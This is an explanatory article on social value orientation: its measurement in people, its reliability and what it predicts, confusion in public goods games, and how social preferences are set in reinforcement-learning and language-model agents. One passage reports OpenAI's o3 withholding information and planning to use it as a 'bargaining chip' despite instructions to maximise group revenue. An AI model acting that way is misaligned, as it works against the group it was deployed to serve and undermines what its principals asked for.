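# Social value orientation and engineered social preferences in AI agents

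## What does it mean to set how much an agent cares about others?

Social value orientation (SVO) is the weight a person gives to another's outcome relative to their own. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s to explain why people who play the same game for the same money choose differently. Some try to get the most for themselves, some try to do well together, and a few will give up money to finish ahead of the other player. SVO is one of several social preferences, which are preferences about who gets what. Another is a dislike of inequality. Computer scientists have since built these preferences into AI agents as numbers or instructions that a designer can change.

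In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) trained software agents to collect apples in a simulated orchard, where each apple was worth one point. A picked apple grew back only while another apple remained nearby, so picking the last apple in a patch destroyed the patch permanently. The agents had the same kind of neural network, the same learning algorithm and the same orchard, but they learned from different scores. Each agent's score was its points from apples minus a penalty, which grew as the split of rewards between the agent and its group moved away from a target split. The researchers gave different agents different targets. Over 100 test episodes, agents with more generous targets more often left the last apple in a patch unpicked.

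McKee and colleagues deliberately made the two kinds of agent differ in what counted as a good result. They did not measure whether the agents were equally good at finding and picking apples, so equal skill is an assumption, though a natural one given the shared design.

### Three games

The orchard is a social dilemma: each party gains by defecting, yet all are worse off if all defect. The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces to an experiment of early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A common set of payoffs, which appears in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, is 5, 3, 1 and 0. The row player's payoff comes first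 in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 5 for defecting on a cooperator (the temptation), 3 for mutual cooperation (the reward), 1 for mutual defection (the punishment), and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Row does better by defecting whether Column cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). The same holds for Column, so two players who each consider only their own payoff both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would also be worse than mutual cooperation, since each player would average only 2.5.

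When Row switches from defecting to cooperating, Row loses 2 points and Column gains 3 if Column is cooperating. If Column is defecting, Row loses 1 and Column gains 4. In both cases Row loses less than Column gains, so a player who gave enough weight to the other's gain would no longer face the same dilemma.

The public goods game extends this to a group. In an example from *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), four players have \$20 each and decide how much to put into a pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone contributes \$10, the \$40 pool doubles to \$80, and each player ends with \$30. If one player contributes nothing and the others give \$10 each, the free-rider ends with \$35 and the contributors with \$25. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the player who gave it, but also gives 50 cents to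 each of the other three. Experimenters usually run the game over many rounds. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), players received 20 coins a round, chose a contribution, and then saw what each of the others had put in. Without an additional rule such as punishment, contributions tend to fall from round to round.

A player who contributes nothing may be selfish, or may simply expect the others to contribute nothing. The dictator game removes the second possibility. One player, the dictator, divides a sum with a recipient who has no move, so the dictator doesn't have to predict or fear the recipient's response. A dictator who wanted only money would keep everything, but about 64% of dictators give something, and the average gift is about 28% of the sum. Because these choices don't depend on what the dictator expects others to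 do, the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure SVO, usually as an angle, consist of small dictator games.

### What kind of agent

"Agent" covers two rather different machines in this field, and a designer sets a social preference differently in each.

A reinforcement learner is a program that improves by trial and error. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard set-up as a loop. The agent observes its surroundings and acts, then the environment changes and returns a number, the reward. The agent acts according to a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability based on what the agent observes. In most recent work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Later rewards count too, usually at a discount. This matters in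 the orchard, where leaving an apple on the tree brings reward only after its neighbours have grown back. The training algorithm uses the reward, but a finished policy can run without it.

In a game with several learners, each agent usually receives its own reward from the environment, which researchers call the extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward is a term the designer adds to it. The penalty in the orchard is an intrinsic reward that depends on what others receive.

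A language-model agent is built from a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the preceding text. A surrounding program describes the situation in a prompt, carries out the action in the model's reply, and puts the result into the next prompt. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran ten such agents, all copies of one model, together for 20 rounds. On its turn, each agent could ask the others for information, send information it held, or submit a finished task, and it kept a running memory of its earlier actions and thoughts.

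The payoffs of a game therefore shape a reinforcement learner's policy directly, over many episodes of training. A language model normally receives them in a prompt after training, and how it responds depends on what it learned from other text.

### Skill and disposition

Agents may fail to cooperate because they lack the skill or the inclination. Cooperative skill is the ability to find and carry out a joint plan. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) sorts the abilities involved into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms. Cooperative disposition is the inclination to use these abilities for joint benefit. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and gives vengefulness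 and valuing a certain fairness concept as examples of tendencies. Voudouris (2026) uses "disposition" in the philosophical sense, which covers both capabilities and propensities, but here it means only the tendency.

An agent can be skilled at cooperating without being disposed to cooperate. If it understands what others want, it can use that knowledge to make a threat as easily as a deal. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* warns that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones.

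Yadav and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the two can diverge. In their game, each task needed several pieces of information scattered among the agents. Sending a piece carried no penalty, the sender kept a copy, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the whole group's revenue, so the agents faced no dilemma. The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system issued every useful request, so success depended on whether the agents shared what others asked for. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so success depended on whether the agents asked for the right pieces and submitted their tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the number a perfect team would complete.

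| Model (all from 2025) | Only sharing tested | Only asking and submitting tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 15% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 26% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work but mostly did not share information, while Gemini-2.5-Flash shared information but could not do the work. With nothing automated, both did badly (17% and 31%, respectively), and someone who saw only those totals might have tried to fix both in the same way. The reasoning the agents wrote before acting is consistent with this explanation. About 39% of o3's entries contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's. In one entry, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A payment for sharing, worth a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled o3's output.

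These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The split is also not perfectly clean. The smaller o3-mini answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary game and reached 50% of the ceiling, but it reached only 17% of it when the system made the requests for it. Simple unwillingness to share does not explain that pattern. The stream of automatic requests may have been hard to handle, in which case the sharing test also measures some skill.

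Most cooperative tasks make it much harder to separate an agent's willingness to cooperate from its ability to do so. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload, which looks mainly like a failure of coordination. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) reported agents that showed a willingness to cooperate but didn't clearly understand how. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* points out that a model may also "cooperate" in a test because it reasons too poorly about strategy to see what it would gain by defecting, and this would give false reassurance about more capable successors.

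### Why one number, and how to set it

If disposition is separate from skill, a designer might hope to adjust it separately. SVO suggests a way to do this, because it represents concern for others as the weight an agent gives their outcomes relative to its own. An agent with a weight of zero ignores the other's outcome. At a weight of one half, a dollar to the other counts like 50 cents to oneself, and at a weight of one, the two count equally. If the weight is negative, the other's loss counts as a gain. The altruist, the individualist, and the competitor thus become positions on one scale, and an experimenter can move an agent along it, hold everything else fixed, and observe the effects.

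A single weight does not capture whether an agent minds being behind more than being ahead, whether it treats some partners better than others, or whether it stops cooperating with those who exploit it. The last omission matters in practice because an agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma scores 0 in every round against one that always defects, while the defector scores 5. The Cooperative AI Foundation separates cooperativeness from pure altruism for this reason, since few people would deploy an agent that anyone can exploit. The weight is therefore best treated as a first approximation of an agent's disposition, attractive because it is easy to vary and to compare with human scores.

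Researchers have four main ways to set how much an agent cares about others. With a reinforcement learner, they can add terms to the reward, as McKee and colleagues did, so that the preference shapes the policy from the start of training. The other three are used mostly with language models. Conditioning describes in the prompt the preferences the model should act on, and leaves the model itself unchanged. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models SVO profiles from human participants and had them play a game in which two players take turns either to end the game with the larger share of a growing pot or to pass. Higher SVO in the prompt generally made the models less likely to end the game. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the prompt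 or the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on chosen examples or rewards. Of the four, fine-tuning probably does the most to determine the dispositions of the language models people use today, but developers have mainly used it to make models helpful and harmless, and its effect on how they treat other agents is largely a by-product. To study one such by-product, the Cooperative AI Foundation has funded a project on whether examples of spite or other attitudes towards others in a model's training data make the model more likely to acquire those goals in later reinforcement learning.

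### Motive or behaviour

The experiment doesn't show that the agent which leaves the last apple cares more about the others, because two different policies could produce the same behavior in the orchard. One might estimate what the rest of the group would lose and leave the apple for that reason. The other might follow a rule such as "do not pick an apple that hangs alone", which training reinforced because it kept the penalty low and which doesn't involve the other agents at all.

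There is a further complication. McKee and colleagues found that the agents with higher settings also kept more distance from the others. An agent with a patch to itself has a selfish reason to spare the last apple, because it will pick the regrown ones. Some of the restraint may therefore be good husbandry by an agent that has learned to stay out of the way. (Staying out of the way does help the group, so the setting was still doing its job.)

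The gap is easier to see with prompts. When Saponara and colleagues gave the models a standard SVO questionnaire without a profile to follow, the scores shifted with the type of prompt and showed order effects, which a stable preference would not produce. The models could still make choices that fit a described preference. The researchers conclude that this ability is enough for simulating human players, and they state outright that language models are neither sentient nor intentional. Someone relying on an agent in an untested situation also needs to know whether changing the setting changes the agent's motive, meaning what its choices aim at, or only its actions. A motive should carry over to cases where the familiar helpful action no longer helps anyone, but a habit or a role from a prompt may not. Neither the spared apples nor the prompted games can show which of the two the setting changes.

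## How is social value orientation measured in people, and what does it predict?

The small dictator games that measure SVO go back to 1968, when the psychologists David Messick and Charles McClintock used decomposed games. In these games, a person chooses between pairs of amounts, one for themselves and one for someone else. Van Lange, Otten and colleagues (1997), in *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations*, trace to this work the usual definition of SVO as a stable preference for certain patterns of outcomes for oneself and others. Calling the preference stable is a factual claim, since people might answer differently next month.

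### From a choice to an angle

Griesinger and Livingston (1973) represented these choices geometrically, plotting each pair of amounts as a point with the chooser's amount on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. A person's orientation is the direction in which they would most like to move on this graph. Someone who ignores the other person's amount wants to move straight right, at 0 degrees. Someone who weighs both amounts equally wants to move up and to the right, at 45 degrees, and a pure altruist wants to move straight up, at 90 degrees. A competitor, who values the other person's loss as much as their own gain, wants to move down and to the right, at −45 degrees.

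The ring measure, which Wim Liebrand introduced in 1984, consists of 24 choices between two pairs of amounts, each pair giving one amount for the chooser and one for another person. In a sample item from *Ring Measure of Social Values*, option A gives the chooser \$14.50 and costs the other \$3.90, while option B gives the chooser \$13 and costs the other \$7. Anyone who picks B gives up \$1.50 to make the other lose a further \$3.10. Plotted with the chooser's amount on one axis and the other's on the second, the pairs lie around a circle, and the point on the circle that a person likes best lies in the direction of their orientation. Adding up the chosen amounts separately for each person gives an arrow whose angle is the chooser's score and whose length shows how consistently they chose.

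Van Lange and colleagues used a shorter test, the triple dominance measure, which sorts people into three categories and gives no angle. It has nine items with three options each. This is the fifth item in *Triple Dominance Measure of Social Value Orientation*, with the totals and differences worked out:

| Option | Self | Other | Joint total | Lead over the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualistic | 560 | 300 | 860 | 260 |
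| Prosocial | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Competitive | 490 | 90 | 580 | 400 |

A person who makes at least six choices of the same kind goes into that category, and anyone else stays unclassified. The competitive option appeals only to someone willing to give up 70 points to widen their lead from 260 to 400 points.

The test is quick but coarse. In the fifth item, the prosocial option gives the chooser 60 fewer points than the individualistic option and the other person 200 more, so anyone who gives the other's points more than 0.3 times the weight of their own should prefer it. This threshold ranges from about 0.24 to 0.37 across the nine items, so the test puts a person with a weight of 0.5 in the same category as a person with a weight of 2. The prosocial option is also always both the even split and the largest total, so the answers don't show whether a person chose it for the equality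 or for the total.

### The slider measure

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, designed a measure to get a fine-grained score from only a few questions. They chose four points on a circle centred on 50 for self and 50 for other, one for each ideal type: altruistic (50 for self, 100 for other), prosocial (85, 85), individualistic (100, 50) and competitive (85, 15). A straight line joins each pair of these points, which gives six items, and the person marks the point they prefer on each line. The table lists the amount for self first, and its last column shows the answers of a hypothetical person who always chooses the most even split available.

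| Item | One end | Other end | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 63, 68 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 75, 75 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |

The score is an angle:

SVO = arctan [ (mean amount to other − 50) / (mean amount to self − 50) ]

The person in the table kept 493 points over the six items, a mean of 82.17, and gave 448, a mean of 74.67. Subtracting 50 from each mean puts the vertex of the angle at the centre of the circle and leaves 32.17 and 24.67. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.767, which is the tangent of 37.48 degrees.

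Murphy and colleagues class people above 57.15 degrees as altruists, those between 22.45 and 57.15 as prosocials, those between −12.04 and 22.45 as individualists, and those below −12.04 as competitors. The person in the table is therefore a prosocial. Many researchers merge the outer categories with their neighbours, which leaves only prosocials and proselfs. Each of the original boundaries lies halfway between the closest scores that perfectly consistent people of neighbouring types can get. A consistent altruist scores 61.39 and a consistent competitor −16.26. A prosocial who wants the largest joint total can score anything from 37.09 to 52.91, because every point on item 5 adds up to 150. An individualist can score anything from −7.82 to 7.82, because item 1 pays them 85 wherever they put the mark. The boundary between individualists and prosocials is therefore 22.45, the midpoint of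 7.82 and 37.09.

These angles are closer together than the ring's, where an altruist would score 90 and a competitor −45, so a slider score doesn't directly give the weight a person puts on another's points. Someone who values each of the other's points at a fixed fraction of their own will choose one end or the other of every line. Across the six items, any weight between 0 and 0.41 produces a score of 7.82, and any weight between 0.43 and 1 produces 37.09. A person with a weight of 0.40 therefore gets the same score as someone with a weight of 0.1, but scores 29 degrees lower than someone with a weight of 0.45.

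Real scores cluster roughly around these values. The most common score in Murphy and colleagues' sample was 7.82, which belongs to people who take the most for themselves whenever generosity would cost them something, but give the other person the full 85 on item 1, where it costs them nothing. Many other people score in between, which means they stop partway along some of the lines, and a fixed weight can't explain that. The slider is good at ranking people, but its score isn't the weight itself.

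### Equality or the largest total

The person in the table wanted equality, yet their 37.48 falls inside the range for people who want the largest total. Nine optional items deal with this. All nine lines cross the diagonal on which both people get the same. One of them runs from 100 for self and 50 for other to 70 for self and 100 for other. Someone who wants equality will stop near 81 each, for a total of about 162. Someone who wants the largest total will go to the far end and take 70 while the other gets 100, for a total of 170. (On three of the nine lines the total is the same everywhere, so only the other six can reveal a wish for a larger one.)

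Murphy and colleagues measured how far each prosocial person's choices were from the most equal options and from those with the largest total, and combined the two distances into an index from 0 (pure equality) to 1 (pure joint gain). Of 79 consistent prosocials, 54% were nearer to equality and 45% nearer to joint gain, although the most common single pattern, at 29%, was pure joint gain. The paper also reports a median of 0.571, which can't be right if more than half the people were below 0.5, so the results support only a rough half-and-half split. Even so, they show that "prosocial" covers two different preferences. If one member of a group could make everyone richer by taking a larger share, prosocials who prefer joint gain would want that member to do so, and those who prefer equality would not.

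### Is the score stable?

In Murphy and colleagues' study, 46 students took the slider measure twice, a week apart. The two sets of scores correlated at r = 0.915, where 1 means perfect agreement, and 41 of the 46 students stayed in the same category. Scores on the ring measure correlated at 0.599 in much the same group, and the triple dominance measure put 70% of people in the same category both times.

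Later studies have mostly found lower figures. *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022) lists one study of 872 people with a correlation of 0.79 over a week, and another with a correlation of only 0.72 after about an hour. It also mentions an Argentine study in which the correlation was 0.75 among students who answered for hypothetical points but 0.35 among 62 who answered for money. The low correlation among paid students probably isn't general, since Murphy and colleagues also paid people according to their choices.

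De Matos Fernandes and colleagues had 495 people, drawn at random from a panel that represents the Dutch population, answer the six items once a month for six months, for hypothetical points. Scores from any two months correlated at between 0.66 and 0.84. Among the 230 people who completed all six rounds, the intraclass correlation was 0.78, so roughly 78% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between people and the rest from changes within the same person. About 12% of people changed category from one month to the next, and those close to the 22.45 boundary were the most likely to do so. The researchers advise against using the categories at all.

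Their reliability figures depend somewhat on whom they excluded. They dropped about 14% of the answer sheets as inconsistent, either because the preferences were intransitive (A over B, B over C, but C over A) or because the person's average choice lay less than 35 points from the centre of the circle. Raising the cutoff to 40 points increased the intraclass correlation to 0.90 but left only 103 people. The slider is most reliable for people whose choices are consistent, so a published reliability figure should come with the rule for exclusions.

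*Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest test so far, which began with 1,009 Americans recruited on an online labour market and paid for their choices. People's rank order on the slider correlated at 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. The two-year correlations were lower for the dictator game (0.45) and the prisoner's dilemma (0.33). Full personality questionnaires were more stable than the slider. Agreeableness, for example, correlated at 0.68 over four years in a separate study. People were also much more consistent in whether they took the other person into account than in how much. The four-year correlation was 0.55 on the line between the altruistic and competitive points, but 0.24 on the line between the altruistic and prosocial points, where both ends are generous.

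Random answers can also produce a score that looks meaningful. Bakker and Dijkstra (2021), in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, found that the slider had the best retest reliability of the three measures, but that it classed the vast majority of random answers as prosocial or individualistic, and few as altruistic or competitive. A person who marks the exact middle of all six lines keeps 80 on average and gives 62.5, which makes an angle of 22.6 degrees, just high enough to count as prosocial. Random answers scatter around the same point and fall on either side of the boundary, in the two categories where most real people belong. The length of the arrow can help detect such answers, because marking every midpoint produces an arrow only 32.5 points long, which would fail the Dutch study's check. Anyone who gives the slider to a respondent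 that might be answering at random, including a language model, needs a check of this kind.

An average score can mislead in a similar way. Frei and colleagues' participants averaged 23.9 degrees, just inside the prosocial range, which suggests that the typical participant was mildly prosocial. But the scores clustered near 10 and near 35, so relatively few participants fit that description.

### What does a score predict?

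In a second study, Murphy and colleagues had 100 people complete the slider and then play a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma, with real money at stake in both. People with higher scores cooperated more often, but the correlation was only 0.239.

Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 82 studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between social value orientation (SVO) and cooperation. The correlation was 0.39 in studies that did not pay participants and 0.23 in those that did, perhaps because it costs nothing to be consistently generous with imaginary money. It was also somewhat higher in games where people contribute to a common pool (0.29) than in games where they take from one (0.22). Balliet and colleagues had expected SVO to matter more in games that people play only once, where nobody can build a reputation or retaliate,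 but they did not find this.

In *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of 51 personality traits in six economic games. SVO had the highest correlation with prosocial behaviour, at 0.26 after a correction for measurement error. Guilt proneness followed at 0.22, and honesty-humility, which covers sincerity and fairness towards others, at 0.20. Self-control and conscientiousness had almost no relation to prosocial behaviour.

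SVO's first place is less impressive than it sounds because, as Thielmann and colleagues point out, SVO tests consist of choices that closely resemble the games. Some of the correlation is therefore just one game predicting another. Guilt proneness doesn't have this advantage, and its correlation is within 0.04 of SVO's. The gap between paid and unpaid studies also looks doubtful, because Thielmann and colleagues found no clear sign of it for SVO after accounting for the type of game, the group size and whether people played more than once. Their analysis is newer and covers many more studies (182 separate samples for SVO in social dilemmas alone), so it deserves more trust on this point.

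SVO predicted behaviour better in some games than in others. The correlation was 0.32 in the dictator game and 0.28 in social dilemmas. It reached 0.40 for the second player in the trust game, who receives money from the first player and decides how much to give back, although that figure comes from only six samples. It was −0.03 for the second player in the ultimatum game, who can only accept the first player's proposed split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. Thielmann and colleagues' explanation is that SVO predicts behaviour when a player has an opportunity to gain at another's expense, which the second player in the ultimatum game does not. Within social dilemmas, the correlation was also higher when the players' interests conflicted more sharply.

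Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Van Lange and colleagues cite studies that link SVO to helping, to how people choose to commute, and to the sacrifices they make in close relationships. But Frei and colleagues note that an earlier analysis of the first two rounds of their panel found only a weak relation between slider scores and the good deeds people reported, such as giving food or money to a homeless person. Self-reports are unreliable, and good deeds depend on having the time and the chance, so the weak relation is not strong evidence against the slider. It is still a reason not to assume that the laboratory correlations hold in daily life.

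### Guessing one person's choice

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is about 6% for a correlation of 0.239 and 9% for 0.30. If half of all players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate and SVO scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.239 means that about 60% of players with above-average scores cooperate, compared with about 40% of those with below-average scores. Predicting that players in the first group will cooperate and those in the second will not would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With a correlation of 0.39, the highest figure above for social dilemmas, the same method would be right about 66% of the time.

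The score is even less helpful for predicting individual choices when most people cooperate anyway. If 70% cooperate overall, the same correlation of 0.239 means that roughly 79% of the higher-scoring half and 61% of the lower-scoring half cooperate, so the best guess for a member of either half is still "cooperate". The score is far more useful for predicting how groups will differ. An experimenter who forms one large group from the upper half and another from the lower half can be fairly confident that the first will begin with more cooperators.

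These correlations are low partly because a single choice in a game is hard to predict from anything. Frei and colleagues report a correlation of 0.33 between people's choices in the prisoner's dilemma and their own choices in the same game two years later. Thielmann and colleagues put the typical correlation between one person's behaviour in two different games at about 0.40. By comparison, 0.24 or 0.30 is respectable for six questions about dividing points. Some of the remaining variation is chance, and some comes from things the slider leaves out by design, above all what a player expects the other to do.

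## Does a person's score reveal a motive?

One line on the slider runs from 100 points for the chooser and 50 for the other person to 85 points each. A woman who picks the even split gives up 15 points, and a stranger gains 35. Her choice shows that she cares how the stranger does only if she understood its effect and wanted the stranger to gain. She might instead have wanted to follow a rule or to avoid feeling mean. When researchers use her score to explain what she does in a game with two active players, they also have to account for what she thinks the other player will do.

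### Expectations

The goal-expectation hypothesis, which Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel proposed in 1977, holds that people cooperate in a social dilemma only if they want mutual cooperation and expect the other player to cooperate. A prosocial who expects defection will defect in self-defence, so an observer could not tell her from an individualist. Expectations should make little difference to proselfs, who do not want to cooperate.

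Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled several decades of studies to examine how SVO and expectations relate to cooperation. Prosocials expected more cooperation from others than proselfs did, with a correlation of 0.207 between SVO and expectations. Expectations correlated with cooperation at 0.626, about twice the correlation for SVO (0.317).

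They then split the 0.317 link between SVO and cooperation into a part that runs through expectations and a direct part. Among people with the same SVO, the link between expectations and cooperation is about 0.585. Multiplying this by 0.207, the link between SVO and expectations, gives 0.121 for the part that runs through expectations, which leaves 0.196 for the direct part. So nearly 40% of the link between SVO and cooperation may exist because prosocials are more optimistic about other people. The direct part contains everything that goes with a high score except optimism, so it isn't a measure of concern for others either.

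The split also assumes that people form expectations before they decide. Someone who has already decided to cooperate may persuade herself that others will too, and Pletzer and colleagues acknowledge that this would explain the same three correlations equally well. They give two reasons for preferring their own order. Experiments that change what people expect also change how much they cooperate, and the correlation is no stronger when researchers ask about expectations after the choice than before it. The second reason is much weaker, because people can make up their minds before researchers ask them anything.

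Expectations may also change how much a person cares about the other player. Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, define reciprocity as a change in someone's SVO when they learn something about the other person. They cite a 1966 study in which people divided resources very differently depending on whether the other person was a friend, a stranger or an antagonist. A player who expects her partner to defect may therefore fear losing points and also care less about that partner. In that case, some of the 0.121 is concern for the partner after all, but that concern depends on what the player expects the partner to do.

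The results for proselfs are harder to reconcile with Pruitt and Kimmel. Pletzer and colleagues found that expectations and cooperation correlated at 0.684 among prosocials and 0.581 among proselfs. The difference was not statistically significant, though only ten studies reported the two groups separately. Yet a player who wants only points should be more tempted to defect when she expects cooperation. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains her 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

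A proself player might cooperate in a repeated game to keep a useful partner. But among proselfs the correlation was higher in one-off games (0.650) than in repeated ones (0.439), although each figure comes from just five studies. Perhaps many people classed as proself do care about fairness once they trust the other player. Or perhaps they don't realise that defecting earns them more whatever the other player does.

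### Confusion

Experimenters can check for that kind of mistake by removing everyone else who could benefit. In most of these public goods games, the experimenter multiplies the four players' contributions by 1.6 and divides the total equally, so a player loses 0.6 of each unit she contributes, whatever the others do. The experimenter then replaces the other three players with computers that contribute random amounts, and tells her so. Her contributions now help nobody else, so if she contributed only to help her groupmates, she should stop.

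People mostly keep contributing when the other players are computers. Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban ran an early version of this experiment in 2002, and *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion* (2011) reports that their participants contributed 28.6% of their money with computers and 52.8% with people. In *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, Houser and Kurzban concluded that confusion accounts for about half of all cooperation in the standard game. They conceded that someone might contribute to a computer's pool to save the experimenter money, but most participants seem unlikely to think of this.

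Earlier researchers had sorted players of public-goods games into types, chiefly free riders, who contribute nothing, and conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. Many economists took conditional cooperators to want fair outcomes. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found the same types among people playing with computers. According to figures ZME Science quotes from the paper, half of the 72 players were conditional cooperators and 21% were free riders. Players who misunderstood the game also cooperated more.

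Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, repeated the test with 616 people in Lausanne, most of them students. In a single round with computers, 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41%. The participants then played nine rounds with real people. After each round, some groups saw only what their groupmates had contributed, some saw only their own earnings, and the rest saw both or neither.

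This tested why contributions usually fall. If disappointed cooperators are retaliating against free riders, contributions should fall when players can see what the others gave. If players are learning that contributing loses money, contributions should fall when they can see their earnings. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among players who saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only their groupmates' contributions. Showing players their earnings as well as their groupmates' contributions also made the decline faster, even though anyone who understood the game could have worked out the earnings themselves.

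At the end, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether a player who wants to earn the most in a single round should consider what the others contribute. The answer is no, and only 25% got it right. When asked about their motives with human partners, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, 28% said they had wanted equal outcomes, and 12% said they had put the group's earnings first.

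Misunderstanding does not explain everything in these data, though. Of the 153 people who answered the question correctly, 75 had still contributed in a second round with computers shortly before. A few may have guessed the answer, or believed that some fixed positive amount was best. Others may contribute out of habit when invited to in a game. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports an experiment in which 845 people stated in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by their groupmates. They did this once for human groupmates and once for computers. Contributions to computers were 89% as large as those to people, and only 7% of participants cooperated conditionally with people while giving computers nothing. The paper argues that if an ingrained habit of cooperating explains the gifts to computers, it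 could also explain the gifts to anonymous strangers.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, replied that earlier participants had not had enough training. They made participants answer a quiz about the incentives correctly before playing. Participants then contributed significantly more when playing with people than with computers, and the mix of types also differed. By the researchers' own test, only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other misunderstood the game. Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms may explain most of what people still gave to computers.

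Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, objected that 74% of participants in the second experiment got the 2016 comprehension question wrong, even after passing the quiz. Wang and colleagues had used an easier question: how much should a player contribute to earn the most in a one-off game if the others have contributed 30 units in total? The 2016 question was whether the best contribution in any one round depends on what the others contribute. Strømland and colleagues argue that anyone who understands the game should get both right, and that the 2016 question can also identify people who think their contribution can influence the others within the same round.

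The 74% probably exaggerates how many people contributed by mistake, because nearly all of them could find the best contribution when given a concrete case. But Wang and colleagues' figures of 2.5% and 4% look too low. Strømland and colleagues cite an earlier study of 2,042 people in which about 40% failed a question much like Wang's, also after a quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues cannot show that the training made the difference without a comparison group that had less of it. Replying to Strømland and colleagues, Wang and colleagues maintained that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

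A more direct test is to tell people which strategies would earn the most for themselves and for the group. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) did this with some participants in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* and found no statistically significant effect on contributions. If most contributions were mistakes, this information should have reduced them noticeably. Confusion seems to be common, but it is therefore unlikely to be the only reason people contribute.

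Confusion is also a smaller problem for the SVO score than for the games. The slider shows both people's amounts for every option, so participants don't have to multiply or guess what others will do. Mistakes in the games would mostly weaken the correlation between scores and cooperation, unless people with high scores are more easily confused.

### Norms and self-image

A person can fully understand the game and still give for reasons that have little to do with the recipient. Someone who cares about the others' gains should contribute more when each unit contributed benefits them more. In the one-off games of *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, people did not contribute more, although only 2.8% said they had not fully understood the task. One would expect this from people who contribute what they think a decent person would.

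Valerio Capraro and David Rand have proposed that a general preference for doing what seems morally right explains much of the giving in anonymous one-off games. *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice* (2018) describes their main test. People chose between an equal outcome and one with a larger total, and the wording made one or the other seem morally right. People who followed the wording were also more generous in a dictator game or a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who cared only about equality, or only about the total, would have ignored the wording.

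Dictator games with a way out provide even stronger evidence. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006), in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me*, asked people to divide \$10 with a recipient, then offered them \$9 to leave the game. If they left, the recipient got nothing and never learned there had been a game. Nobody who cares only about the amounts should accept, because a selfish person would do better to keep all \$10, and a generous one could keep \$9 and give the recipient \$1. Yet 11 of 40 people took the \$9.

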